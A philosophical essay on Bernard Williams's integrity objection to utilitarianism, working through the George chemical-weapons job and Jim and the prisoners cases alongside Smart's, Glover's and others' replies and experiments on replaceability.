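# Bernard Williams's Integrity Objection to Utilitarianism: Jim, George and the Question of AI Successors

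## Utilitarianism, personal projects and responsibility for what others do

The English philosopher Bernard Williams published the integrity objection to utilitarianism in 1973. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. Williams argued that a person who lived by that rule would lose the connection between what they do and what they most care about. He called this a loss of integrity, meaning wholeness rather than honesty. He argued from two invented cases. In one, a chemist could take a job in weapons research. In the other, an army captain invites a traveller to shoot a prisoner.

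According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams (1929–2003) opposed every attempt to codify ethics in a theory, including Kant's, because he thought ethical life too untidy for one. He offered no rival theory of his own. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart, a very plain-spoken utilitarian who taught in Australia, wrote an essay defending utilitarianism, and Williams wrote one against it. Williams had read Smart's essay before he wrote his own, but he did not design his as a point-by-point reply, and much of his argument relies on ideas that Smart never discusses.

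### What Smart defends

Smart's version is act utilitarianism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its own consequences. Rule utilitarians look instead at what would follow if everybody in such circumstances obeyed a certain rule. Smart calls this rule worship. He asks why anyone should keep a rule that exists to promote human happiness when they know that breaking it would do more good. He accepts rules of thumb. For example, a man who sees someone drowning should jump in without first working out whether the swimmer is a dangerous criminal. But when there is time to think, the agent should list the possible actions, including doing nothing, and choose the one with the greatest probable benefit for all sentient beings.

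Smart corrected that last phrase after David Braybrooke criticized it. Suppose one treatment has a 60% chance of curing ten people and otherwise cures nobody, while another is certain to cure nine. The first will probably turn out better. But its probable benefit is six cures (0.6 × 10), compared with nine for the second, so Smart's utilitarian picks the second.

The agent counts for exactly one in this sum. Smart insists that the feeling behind utilitarianism is benevolence, not altruism, because an altruist puts others first, and two altruists at a door would each wait forever for the other to go through. He is equally firm that if it makes sense for me to put up with the dentist now to avoid toothache later, it also makes sense to choose a pain like the dentist's for Jones if nothing else will spare Robinson a pain equal to my toothache.

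The principle also does not require any particular kind of beneficiary. Smart notes that if a contented sheep were as good as a contented philosopher, we ought to let the human population shrink and breed many more sheep. He finds this hard to accept, and adds that replacing most of humanity with contented animals could never become a practical issue.

Smart does not claim to prove any of this. He thinks ultimate moral principles express attitudes, and he hopes sympathetic readers will find they share his. Where the principle clashes with a particular moral judgement, he is inclined to doubt the judgement, which may be left over from an older way of thinking. So a case in which the utilitarian answer feels wrong is, by itself, a weak objection to his view. Williams seems to have seen this, since he asks readers of his two cases to consider whether they accept the utilitarian way of looking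 at the question before they consider whether they agree with the answer.

### From states of affairs to negative responsibility

Williams argues against utilitarianism. He thinks some of its faults come from its concern with happiness and others from its being a form of consequentialism. Consequentialists hold that only the value of an act's outcomes can make the act right or wrong. Utilitarians are the consequentialists who measure that value in happiness. A handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* describes utilitarianism as consequentialism combined with welfarism, the claim that only individual well-being makes an outcome good.

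Williams replaces the rough definition with a more precise test. For a consequentialist, calling an act right implies that the resulting state of affairs, which may include the act itself, is better than any other the agent could have brought about. Non-consequentialists can deny this. The rough definition is too broad because "someone's having acted from duty" is also a state of affairs, so a follower of Kant could pass for a consequentialist who happens to value it. Defining consequentialists as people who give no value to actions in themselves would be too narrow, because people enjoy some activities for their own sake and a utilitarian has to count that.

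In his example, a man can keep his promise, but if he does, several other people will break theirs. Someone who is not a consequentialist may agree that the world is better when more people keep their promises, and still think that this man should keep his, because it is not his business to make sure that the others keep theirs. A consequentialist who valued kept promises and nothing else would have to tell him to break his word, because one broken promise is better than several. Denying consequentialism in this sense does not commit anyone to absolute prohibitions. A person can hold that it is sometimes right to do what leaves the world a little worse, and also that any kind of act would be justified if it were needed to prevent a bad enough catastrophe.

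If value lies only in states of affairs, it is a short step to negative responsibility, the doctrine that I am as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I bring about. Suppose I refrain from doing X, knowing that X would lead to outcome O1 and that refraining will lead to a worse outcome, O2. O2 may come about through another person's decision to take the opportunity I have left them. On this view, their decision is one more link in the chain of causes. The description of O2 already includes any enjoyment or suffering they get from acting, and it makes no further difference that they acted and I did not. So in deciding what to do, I weigh O2 just as I would the result of my own action.

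Williams also describes negative responsibility as impartiality taken to its extreme. Many people who are not consequentialists accept that the fact that a benefit comes to me rather than to you is no moral reason to prefer it. Negative responsibility extends this rule from who receives benefits and harms to who produces them, so the fact that I would do the harm rather than you is no moral reason either. Williams says the agent becomes just "a locus of causal intervention in the world". He grants that this can look like a more serious attitude than its rivals, but he thinks its high-mindedness is part of what is wrong with it. Accepting the familiar rule does not commit anyone to the extended one, however. A judge can refuse to favour her own brother in court and still think it matters whether she or somebody else takes a bribe. The extended rule follows if we add the claim that only states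 of affairs have ultimate value.

Smart discusses the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. He says that the blacksmith acted very wrongly, given what followed, but that it would be pointless to blame him much. He regards talk of *the* responsibility for the defeat as metaphysical nonsense, and thinks we should ask instead whom it would be useful to blame. A utilitarian can therefore accept negative responsibility without accusing bystanders. Williams can accept all of this too. By "responsibility" he means only what an agent must take into account when deciding what to do, and he thinks consequentialists get this wrong.

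Williams sets aside the obvious objection to the doctrine, that doing harm is worse than letting it happen. He agrees that this distinction matters a great deal, and doubts that any moral outlook could manage without it. But he thinks it is unclear and tends to break down in very difficult cases, just when one needs to rely on it. For example, it is hard to say whether a doctor who switches off a ventilator does something or stops doing something. Williams also sets aside the complaint that utilitarians owe the world a limitless amount of work. He thinks this is a real problem, but it does not bear directly on an emergency in which nobody would accept "that's none of my business" as an answer.

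Williams wants to distinguish my projects from someone else's. The MIT lecturer uses an example to separate this from the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. Someone could think that a person who watches a baby slip under the bathwater and does nothing is just as responsible as one who pushes it under, and still hold that nobody is as responsible for other people's acts as for their own. The lecturer then asks whether it matters, when I decide whether to send money for famine relief, that corrupt officials caused the famine rather than a drought.

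Most people would surely say it matters little whether someone else caused the famine. If Williams meant that harm counts for less with me whenever another person helps cause it, the famine would be a serious counterexample. I do not think he meant this, and he says nothing so simple. He objects to what happens to the agent's own decision when other people's projects, including their worst ones, help to determine what the agent must do. Sending money to the hungry does not usually require the giver to act against deeply held beliefs. Still, the example shows that "someone else did it" is not enough to support the argument, and that much depends on what Williams means by a project.

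### Projects, commitments and ground projects

Williams uses "project" to mean almost anything that a person wants or pursues. Some projects are desires for things for oneself, one's family and one's friends, including the necessities of life and, when life is easier, objects of taste. Others are intellectual, cultural and creative interests, which Williams lists separately because some people identify with them far more deeply than with their tastes, though he is scornful of utilitarians who call them "higher" pleasures. Projects also include causes, such as Zionism or the abolition of chemical and biological weapons, and pursuits that flow from a general disposition, such as a hatred of injustice, cruelty or killing.

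Besides their other projects, a utilitarian agent has the project of bringing about the best outcomes. Williams argues that this project depends on there being other projects. If the best outcome is, for the most part, the one in which people's projects succeed together as far as possible, then somebody has to want something besides the best outcome. In a town where everyone wanted only that everyone's wants be satisfied, nobody would have a specific want for others to satisfy, and the general project would be, in Williams's word, "vacuous".

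This argument works best against utilitarians who think of well-being as people getting what they want, as Williams assumes most modern ones do. He allows that a good outcome may also contain pleasant experiences that fulfil nobody's project, and an older sort of utilitarian could try to avoid the vacuity by relying on those alone. Smart explores this idea by describing experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for hours to stimulate themselves, and imagining a future in which people do a little work and spend their evenings stimulating their own brains in the same way. A pure hedonist, he says, would have to call this the millennium. Smart is reluctant to agree. His own reaction is "Surely not", though he ends by treating the matter as an ultimate difference of attitude.

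Williams argues that a utilitarian with a sensible view of human desire will count people's moral projects in the sum. Someone might exclude a project such as opposing cruelty because it already concerns other people's interests, and so belongs on the higher level with the project of maximising. Williams replies that the same reasoning would exclude every desire that is not plainly selfish, leaving people with only appetites and impersonal benevolence. A utilitarian who includes these projects will also accept that one thing that makes people happy is being absorbed in something other than happiness.

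Williams calls a project a commitment when a person is so taken up with it that it is part of what their life is about. People can be committed to a person, a cause, an institution, a career, their own genius or the pursuit of danger. He grants, for the sake of argument, that every worthwhile commitment makes its owner happier, and that research may find committed people less prone to breakdown and suicide. But he insists that the commitment is not itself a pursuit of happiness. A woman who gives her life to an orchestra may be happy because of it, but her aim is for the orchestra to play well.

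In the 1973 essay, Williams writes of commitments. Writers on the objection often also use the term "ground project", which Williams (1976) introduced three years later in *Persons, Character and Morality*. A ground project is a project, or set of projects, that is closely bound up with a person's existence and gives meaning to their life to a significant degree. A person may have one for most of their life or only part of it. Scripter (2024), in *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living*, explains the idea through what Williams called categorical desires. A wish to do the dishes is conditional on the assumption that one will be alive. Someone wondering whether to go on living needs a categorical desire, one that settles the question, such as the desire to see a child grow up. Most people have many such desires and never notice them, because the question does not come up.

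A ground project is more specific than a commitment. A teacher may be deeply committed to her school and still have plenty to live for when it closes. Williams held that people usually have a nexus of ground projects, and that a person would have to lose all or most of them for life to lose its meaning. Ground projects may also be altruistic and may call for self-sacrifice, as the chapter *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* notes in reconstructing the idea.

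Critics have objected to both halves of the term. Susan Wolf, whom Scripter quotes, thinks that "project" suggests a definite task that one takes on and finishes, which is an odd description of a marriage or a friendship. This looks like a complaint about the word, since Williams plainly meant to include relationships. Harry Frankfurt makes the deeper objection that Williams has the order backwards in saying we want to live because we have projects. Frankfurt thinks we look for projects because we are going to live anyway and would rather not be bored, and that only the seriously depressed need a project to keep them going. Williams had conceded that the drive to stay alive is, and had better be, stronger than any reasons people can give for it. But he thought that once a person really asks whether to go on, the drive alone cannot settle the question, and they need something else to want.

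Frankfurt may well be right about most people most of the time. If so, his objection damages Williams's later notion of a ground project but not the 1973 argument, which requires only that people have commitments, whether or not their will to live depends on them.

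## George and the chemical weapons job

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is finding it extremely hard to get work. His poor health rules out some jobs. His wife works to support the family, but they have great difficulty looking after their small children, and the strain is doing harm, especially to the children. An older chemist who knows all this says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare.

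The older man answers that he is not too keen on it himself, but that George's refusal will not make the job or the laboratory go away. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He admits in confidence that he is making the offer partly because this man's zeal alarms him. George's wife, to whom George is deeply attached, sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. Williams asks what George should do.

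The details leave George few easy ways out, since he cannot tell himself that his family will manage or that his refusal will hold up the research, and he cannot refuse for his wife's sake. In Smart and Williams, Williams concedes that such examples restrict the options arbitrarily, and he thinks the complaint applies especially to this one. A real George might look for teaching work, or ask the older chemist to find a third candidate who is lazy and has no objections. Williams invites readers who feel cheated to rework the story. He has less patience with anyone who refuses to discuss imaginary cases at all, because discussing a real decision also requires imagining how things might have been slightly different.

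### What a utilitarian would add up

Williams thinks a utilitarian would tell George to take the job, and would regard this as obviously right. The invented figures below illustrate why, though only their relative sizes matter. The figures for weapons research are expected values, calculated in the same way as Smart's probable benefits, because the older man says only that the rival is likely to work harder.

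| | George accepts | George refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the weapons research | −60 | −100 |
| Welfare of George's family | +10 | −20 |
| Welfare of the rival | 0 | +5 |
| Total | −50 | −115 |

Refusing the job is worse than taking it by 65. The rival's faster research adds 40 to the difference and the family's hardship adds 30, while the rival's enjoyment of the post subtracts 5.

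Suppose the older man has misjudged the rival, and the research would go equally fast under either of them. The expected harm is then −100 whatever George does, and the totals are −90 for accepting and −115 for refusing. A utilitarian would still conclude that George should take the job, for his family's sake, so the rival's zeal strengthens the case for accepting but isn't necessary to it.

George's opposition to chemical weapons is not in the table. A utilitarian will count it only if it affects somebody's well-being, most obviously by making George miserable in the job.

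### George's distress

Suppose George's misery counts as a loss of 15. Accepting the job then totals −65, which is still far better than −115 for refusing. His distress could change the answer, but only if it exceeded 65, or 25 if the rival were no more zealous than George. Williams agrees that George's feelings are a fairly large part of what is at stake, but he argues that a utilitarian cannot consistently use them to justify a refusal.

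George would presumably be distressed because he would think he was doing something wrong. If the table is right before his distress is counted, he would be doing the right thing by utilitarian standards, and his distress would rest on a mistake. A thoroughly rational utilitarian in his place would not feel it. George does feel it, but a utilitarian will think such feelings do no good and will not want to encourage them by giving them a lot of weight.

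Perhaps such feelings should still count for a little, since classical utilitarians claim to take the world as it is and to count unhappiness of every kind. Williams replies by imagining a society with a small racial minority that does the other citizens no particular harm. The others are so prejudiced that they find the sight of these people, and even the knowledge that they are there, very disagreeable. Attempts to change the majority's feelings would be slow and would probably fail. Somebody proposes removing the minority. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that removal would lower the well-being of each of 1,000 people by 50 units and raise that of each of a million others by 0.1. The losses come to 50,000 and the gains to 100,000, so a utilitarian who counts every discomfort has to favour removal.

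A utilitarian who finds this unacceptable can refuse to count pain that comes only from holding views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. Williams thinks this is reasonable, since rational utilitarians would discount such feelings in themselves. But George's distress is exactly this kind of pain, so it drops out of the sum along with the majority's discomfort, and the total for accepting the job goes back to −50.

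This is a strong argument against anyone who wants to count George's distress and ignore the majority's. A determined utilitarian could count both, and hope that in practice driving people out would always do more harm than good because of its other effects. There is some reason to count pains that rest on mistakes. If a lodger is terrified because she wrongly believes her room is haunted, a kind landlord will still move her. But on the figures in the table, a utilitarian who counts George's 15 still tells him to take the job.

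A more serious gap in Williams's argument is that it excludes only George's pain itself. If George came home so wretched that his children suffered more than they had when he was out of work, their suffering would not depend on anyone's moral views, and a utilitarian would have to count it. In some families, that suffering might be enough to justify refusing the job. Williams would not welcome this justification, however, because a George who turned the job down to avoid becoming a worse father would be refusing for a reason that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Williams does think that George's wife has some reason to care about his integrity, but he finds it unclear how a utilitarian would describe that reason.

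### The example he would set

A utilitarian might also argue that George should refuse because of his influence on other people. Williams takes precedent seriously and credits Edmund Burke with seeing its importance. Once somebody has done a thing, others find it easier to believe that they may do it too. But the precedent can change a utilitarian's answer only if people in relevantly different circumstances wrongly think their case is like George's. If taking the job is the best thing to do in his circumstances, then anyone in the same circumstances who copies him also does the best thing.

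People do make such mistakes, and Williams says that utilitarians should count the results. But they should be realistic about who will hear of the act and whether others follow the agent. Such considerations weighed heavily with Sir Thomas More, the former Lord Chancellor whom Henry VIII executed. George is an unknown chemist, and most people who might take a job like this have probably already made up their minds.

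Williams complains more generally that utilitarians who appeal to remote effects accept flimsy predictions when these lead to the respectable answer. For example, they accept that one lie will make the world less truthful. They would want much better evidence before doing something shocking.

### The verdict, and the cost of dropping a commitment

Williams gives only one sentence to whether George should refuse the job. After describing how utilitarians must treat their own deepest commitments, he says it is "not hard to see" that, from this perspective, the utilitarian solution would be wrong in George's case. He has also just said that such considerations do not by themselves solve practical dilemmas. He does not discuss how dangerous the rival would have to be before George ought to accept, or what George owes his children. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes from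 Pomona College, describes the common complaint that Williams has nothing constructive to tell George except that he should consult his commitments, and that utilitarians will want George to ask whether those commitments are worth having.

In Williams's defense, George would spend his working days, perhaps for years, advancing the kind of warfare he opposes, and he would have to do it well enough to keep the job. It is hard to see how much of his commitment would survive. This is a reason to think he would lose something important by taking the job, but it does not show that his loss would be greater than the harm of refusing, which would fall on his children and on whoever the weapons might one day kill.

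Some utilitarians reply that they can count this loss too. If taking the job means giving up his commitment, George also loses the effect it would have had for decades on how he voted, what he campaigned for and what he told his friends. Losing it would also shake his sense of who he is, which most people find painful. Suppose his opposition to chemical weapons does good worth 1 a year for forty years, and losing it does him further harm worth 15. The total loss is 55, which is less than the 65 by which accepting beats refusing, so he should take the job. If his opposition does good worth 2 a year, the total is 95 and he should refuse.

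This reply is better than the appeal to distress. The good that George would no longer do is not a feeling, so Williams's argument about irrational feelings gives no reason to exclude it. The reply also explains why a utilitarian might advise people against giving up a serious commitment for a modest gain. It is less certain that George would have to give his up. He could take the job and go on disapproving, as the older chemist seems to do in a mild way. But if his salary depended on the laboratory, he might well find its critics less convincing each year.

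This reply does not meet Williams's point, because it makes George's commitment count only for the good it does. If the rival's research would do expected harm of 150 instead of 100, refusing would be worse by 115, and George should take the job even though his convictions are the same. If another chemist opposed the weapons just as deeply but never voted, campaigned or mentioned it to anyone, his commitment would count for very little. Williams objects to letting a calculation of consequences decide the matter, and the reply only makes that calculation more careful. Utilitarians may answer that the calculation should decide, and that a commitment which does no good has no claim on anybody. That position is consistent, but it rejects Williams's view of commitments and does not show that Williams overlooked a bad consequence.

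### "If I don't, someone worse will"

People use the older chemist's argument to defend many things. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a simpler version in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), which the journal *Etyka* later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is also a scientist considering work on chemical and biological weapons, who says, truly, that somebody else will do it if he does not. Glover points out that somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, a gas chamber supervisor or a torturer for the South African police. If the excuse is good enough for the scientist, it seems good enough for them, and most people would not take it seriously from a torturer. Yet Glover thinks that anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the excuse very hard to refute.

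Asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not help. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argues that a utilitarian who asks this has to describe the act fully, as taking such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. If every qualified scientist offered a job in those circumstances took it, the research would be unaffected, just as it would be if only one did.

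George also differs from someone who adds a tiny amount to a large harm. In Glover's well-known example, a hundred armed bandits descend on a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they feel scruples, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans each. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can claim to have done nobody any noticeable harm. Glover replies that each is responsible for a hundredth of the harm done to every villager. This works for the bandits because one who stayed at home would leave a bean in every bowl, whereas the rival would take George's place if he turned down the job.

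Glover is more hopeful that the side effects give a reason to refuse. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not bother to do. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Influencing a few colleagues may be enough for a small effect, even if George is, as Williams thought, too obscure to set a precedent.

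Glover also sees a danger in taking the job intending to do it badly. The scientist would have to work just hard enough to avoid dismissal and hide what he was doing, and people who practise deceit at work find it difficult to keep it out of the rest of their lives. He might also feel a self-disgust that reasoning could not remove, as an atheist brought up to go to church may feel guilty about lying in bed on a Sunday morning. Glover thinks too much of this could destroy the self-respect that people generally need to behave morally at all.

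This matters for George, because in the table he does good mainly by getting less done than the rival would. He need not deceive anyone if he is simply less keen, but if he has to work slowly on purpose, he will have to keep up the deception for as long as the job lasts. But Glover admits that side effects will not always justify a refusal. The scientist in his example, who is very like George, has little influence in his profession, a large family in difficulties and hardly any chance of finding other work.

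Someone in that position who still refuses needs a principle that does not depend on the total outcome. Glover finds one in the Nobel lecture of the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover rejects this principle because people who act on it keep themselves untainted while others are likely to suffer for it. He suspects that it appeals to us because we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire the honesty and loyalty that lead someone to refuse and still think the refusal was a mistake. He grants that Solzhenitsyn's defiance did incalculable good, and that even in freer countries acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But a utilitarian can count these as good consequences.

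Glover also denies that people lose their integrity whenever they discount a moral feeling. He might recoil when he hears about experiments on animals, then think about their importance for medicine and conclude that his first reaction was exaggerated. He would still be the same person, with his integrity intact. That seems right about first reactions, but it is less convincing about George if his opposition to chemical weapons is a commitment in Williams's sense, and so part of what his life is about.

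### Experiments on replaceability

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when they think somebody else will do the harm anyway. They offered 124 people, mostly students, a choice between letting a healthy mouse live and receiving €10 for its death by gas. Another 128 people faced the choice in groups of eight, without knowing the others' choices. If at least one member took the money, eight mice died. The mice were all surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

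Among those who decided alone, 46.0% chose the money. In groups, 58.6% did, although each member's choice could determine whether eight mice died instead of one. Every group contained at least one person who took the money, so all the groups' mice died. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a second experiment gave a clearer result (p = 0.004). This time people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer, and one selfish choice in a group cancelled the whole group's donation of €120. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups. When everyone chose again, the selfish share rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among those deciding alone.

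The less people believed that their own choice would matter, the more often they took the money. The evidence mostly suggests that wanting the money did not cause their doubts. Outsiders with nothing to gain made similar estimates, and the participants greatly overestimated the chance that their choice would matter. Given how people chose in the charity groups, the chance that a person's seven companions would all give was about 0.2%. If the participants had known this, even more of them might have taken the money.

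These results show that many people find the argument persuasive, not that it is a bad one. They also suggest how people who accept the argument can make it true. A group member who expects someone else to take the money has a reason to take it too, and by taking it makes everyone else's same expectation correct. If enough chemists reason as George's older colleague does, there will always be a replacement. Still, George cannot change this by refusing, just as one kind person could not save the mice. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the losses of the energy company Enron. He said that if he had refused, the company would have found another chief financial officer, and that this did not excuse him.

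The participants' choice differed slightly from George's. If one of them turned down the money and another group member took it, the refusal made no difference to the mice, whereas George's refusal would make things worse. Boris Johnson, then a British minister, made this stronger kind of claim in 2016, when he told members of parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries with fewer scruples would quickly take over the trade. Falk and colleagues suspect that such claims are often just excuses. Their suspicion gives George a good reason to check what the older chemist tells him, especially as he needs the salary, but no reason to refuse the job if it turns out to be true.

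Some people refused even when they thought it was useless. Of the mouse-group members who put their chance of making a difference at zero, 17.9% still turned down the money. In another version of the charity experiment, group members chose in turn and could see what had happened so far. Of the 153 people who knew that somebody had already destroyed the donation, eight still gave up their €10. Falk and colleagues think such people were following a moral rule regardless of consequences, though they allow that some may have made a mistake. Some may simply not have wanted to take money for such a thing, whatever rule they would have given if asked. George's refusal would be like theirs, except that they gave up only €10, and he would give up his family's security and let the research go faster.

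## Jim and the twenty prisoners

Jim, who is in South America on a botanical expedition, arrives by accident in the central square of a small town. Soldiers have tied twenty people up against a wall. Most of them are terrified and a few are defiant. The captain questions Jim, then explains that there have been protests against the government and that his men are about to shoot these twenty inhabitants, chosen at random, to deter others from protesting.

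Jim is an honoured visitor from abroad, so the captain offers him a guest's privilege. He may kill one of the prisoners himself, and the captain will let the others go to mark the occasion. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty, as he was about to do when Jim arrived. Jim remembers the adventure stories he read as a boy and wonders whether he could grab a gun and hold up the soldiers, but this would clearly get everyone killed, including him. The prisoners and the other villagers understand the offer and are begging him to accept it.

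Williams calls the prisoners "Indians", and philosophers usually know the case as "Jim and the Indians". Many of them retell it from memory, with small changes. Some make Pedro the captain and have him make the offer, but in the original, in Smart and Williams, the captain decides what will happen and Pedro only does the shooting. Lenman (2004), in *Utilitarianism and Obviousness*, gives the number of prisoners as ten rather than twenty.

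### What the prisoners stand to gain

A utilitarian will tell Jim to shoot, since one death is better than twenty. Even a prisoner who cared only about himself would beg Jim to accept the offer. If Jim refuses, every prisoner is certain to die, but if he accepts and picks his victim at random, each has a 95% chance of living.

The person Jim shoots also loses almost nothing, because Pedro would have shot him a few minutes later. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others is in a very different position, because the patient would otherwise have lived and has not asked for the operation. Someone who thinks it is wrong to sacrifice one person for others could therefore still think that Jim may shoot. Whether he may would be less clear if the captain chose the victim and picked a defiant prisoner, who might prefer to die with his neighbours than to go along with the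 captain's offer.

Jim could try to escape the dilemma by doubting that the captain will keep his word, but Williams (1976) calls this a cop-out in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. If the captain keeps his promise with probability p, and otherwise has the rest shot anyway, accepting leads to an average of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 20 = 20 − 19p deaths, compared with 20 for refusing. Even if p is only 0.1, accepting saves an average of 1.9 lives. A broken promise would matter more if hijackers told Jim to kill somebody who was otherwise safe, since he might then add a death and prevent none.

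This calculation assumes, as Williams does, that there is no chance the captain will spare everyone if Jim refuses, and nothing in the story suggests that he would. If the chance were q, refusing would lead to 20(1 − q) deaths on average, and accepting would be better only if 19p were greater than 20q. If the captain keeps half his promises, Jim should refuse if he thinks it more than 47.5% likely that the captain is bluffing.

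Williams allows that the more horrible an act is, the surer one should be that it will work. But he objects to people who treat a broken promise as quite likely when it is merely possible. He thinks they make the same mistake as utilitarians who appeal to far-fetched side effects, because both are looking for a consequentialist argument to support a feeling that has nothing to do with consequences.

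### Pedro's act and Jim's refusal

Williams agrees that if Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can rightly say that he could have prevented the killings. He also agrees that the killings would be an outcome of Jim's refusal, simply because Pedro would not have carried them out if Jim had accepted. But Williams denies that Jim would have made them happen. To do that, Jim would have to make Pedro shoot, and refusing the captain's offer does not make Pedro shoot. If the captain replied that Jim had left him no alternative, he would be lying, because he could still free the prisoners.

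Williams therefore thinks it is misleading to speak of Jim affecting the world through Pedro. Pedro has intentions and projects of his own, and Jim's refusal gives him an opportunity to carry them out. Williams finds it more revealing to consider how Pedro's projects affect Jim's decision. Jim had come to look for plants and had no reason to kill anyone. According to a utilitarian, he now has a decisive reason to do so, and only because of what other people plan to do. A utilitarian has to help with other people's good projects and frustrate their bad ones, so both kinds determine what he must do.

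A variation shows how little Pedro matters to the utilitarian calculation. Suppose there is no Pedro, and Jim has to choose between shooting one prisoner and shooting all twenty himself. Clearly he should shoot one. But each choice leads to the same number of deaths as in the original case, so a utilitarian must say that refusing the captain's offer is as wrong as shooting twenty people, except for details such as who feels guilty afterwards. A utilitarian can soften this by judging the act separately from the person. A man who would shoot twenty prisoners when he could have shot one is a danger to everyone he meets, and a man who turns away in horror is not, so there is far more point in blaming the first. Even so, many people will think the two men's acts are themselves different, and not just what they reveal about the men.

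It is less clear that projects explain the difference. Pedro is a soldier under orders and may have no wish to kill anyone. The plan to terrorize the town is the captain's, or the government's. If Jim shoots one prisoner, he does so to save nineteen, not because he has a project of killing people, and the death still serves the captain's plan. So on either choice somebody dies for the sake of a project that is not Jim's, and what changes is whether Jim pulls the trigger.

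Jim may not be fully responsible even for shooting the one prisoner, if what the captain calls a privilege is really coercion. *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility* treats Williams's objections as resting on the principle that a theory may call right or wrong only what agents could reasonably be held responsible for. But if coercion reduces Jim's responsibility for the shot, it also makes accepting the captain's offer easier to defend, which is a problem for anyone using the point against the utilitarian answer.

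Other critics doubted that anything was wrong with negative responsibility, the doctrine that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. *Preliminary objection to Williams*, an online account of the dispute, attributes this criticism to John Harris (1974), in *Williams on negative responsibility and integrity*, and to Nancy Davis (1980). It notes that we naturally try to stop evil people when we come across them. Suppose a school caretaker sees a gunman crossing the playground and could press a button to lock the doors. If she does not bother, nobody would accept the excuse that the killings were the gunman's and that she did not make him do anything.

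The same account suggests a reply for Williams, which is that he objects only to the way utilitarians demand negative responsibility. They expect the agent to view the situation from what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, where the agent's own outlook has no special authority. This reply explains why the caretaker's case is easy. Pressing the button does not conflict with anything she believes in, whereas Jim has to kill a man.

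This makes Williams's position more plausible, but it concedes a lot to Harris and Davis. In 1973 Williams said he was criticizing the notion of negative responsibility, and on this reading the notion survives. Pedro also matters less to the argument. Suppose a landslide were about to bury the twenty prisoners, and Jim could save nineteen of them only by killing the other, who would die in any case. Most people would find this almost as hard as the original case, though it involves no one else's project. In the original case, Jim would also have the unpleasant thought that he was doing what murderers want. He would have reason to resent Pedro and the captain for this, but that seems a weak justification for letting nineteen people die.

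### "Probably right"

Near the end of his discussion in Smart and Williams, Williams says he supposes the utilitarian is "probably right" that Jim should kill one prisoner to save the rest, though wrong about George. He objects that one cannot find this out just by asking the utilitarian's questions. He declines to pursue the matter, but he mentions several questions that a proper discussion would have to consider.

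An account of both cases would first have to treat it as important whether I kill someone myself or another person kills them as a result of my choice. It would then have to explain why this distinction seems to matter less, or differently, for Jim than for George. One possible answer, which Williams does not give, is that Jim would act against his convictions once, in an emergency, and could still hold them the next day, whereas George would act against his every working day. Another is that the people Jim might harm are begging him to go ahead, while the people George's weapons might kill have no say.

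Williams also asks how far a person's objection to killing people is just an application of their objection to people being killed. If Jim objects to killing only because it leaves people dead, he has every reason to accept the offer, because fewer people will die. If he also objects to doing the killing himself, counting deaths does not settle the matter so quickly. Most people seem to have both objections, and it is hard to say how much weight the second should have when the first so strongly favors accepting.

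Williams also asks how much it matters that the people at risk are actual and present in the square, rather than hypothetical, future or somewhere else. The victims of George's research are all three. This may well explain why people react differently to the two cases, but it is harder to see how it could justify the difference. Nerve gas hurts someone far away as much as someone in the room, and a utilitarian will say that George should try to imagine his victims more vividly.

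Williams recognizes that Jim would not have time to work through any of this. He suggests that it might not even be decent to reason about the value of human life while twenty people wait. Their presence might simply move Jim to act without quite knowing why, and Williams suspects that acting this way is very often an exceedingly good thing. Perhaps it is, but relying on it here would be dangerous. The sight of a bound man pleading for his life could just as easily make Jim drop the gun, and then all twenty would die.

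### The charge of squeamishness

If Jim refuses, he can be accused of letting nineteen people die to spare himself a horrible experience. Williams admits that this charge of self-indulgent squeamishness is powerful and can unnerve people, but he argues in Smart and Williams that it gives Jim no new reason to shoot. If Jim thinks that shooting would be wrong, his revulsion expresses that thought. Someone who calls him squeamish is telling him to treat the revulsion as merely an unpleasant feeling, like seasickness, but doing so cannot show him whether the thought is true. If Jim already agrees with the utilitarian, he will already see his revulsion that way, and it will count for practically nothing beside nineteen lives. In either case, the person making the charge is only inviting him to look at things as a utilitarian does. Some people also mean that such self-indulgence is dishonourable,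 but a utilitarian cannot consistently appeal to honour.

Williams thinks the charge is unsettling because most of us are not wholly utilitarian. Our moral feelings, including our sense of what we could live with, are part of how we relate to the world. If I come to regard them as events that happen to me, whose bad effects I can add up, I lose my sense of who I am morally, which is part of what he means by losing one's integrity.

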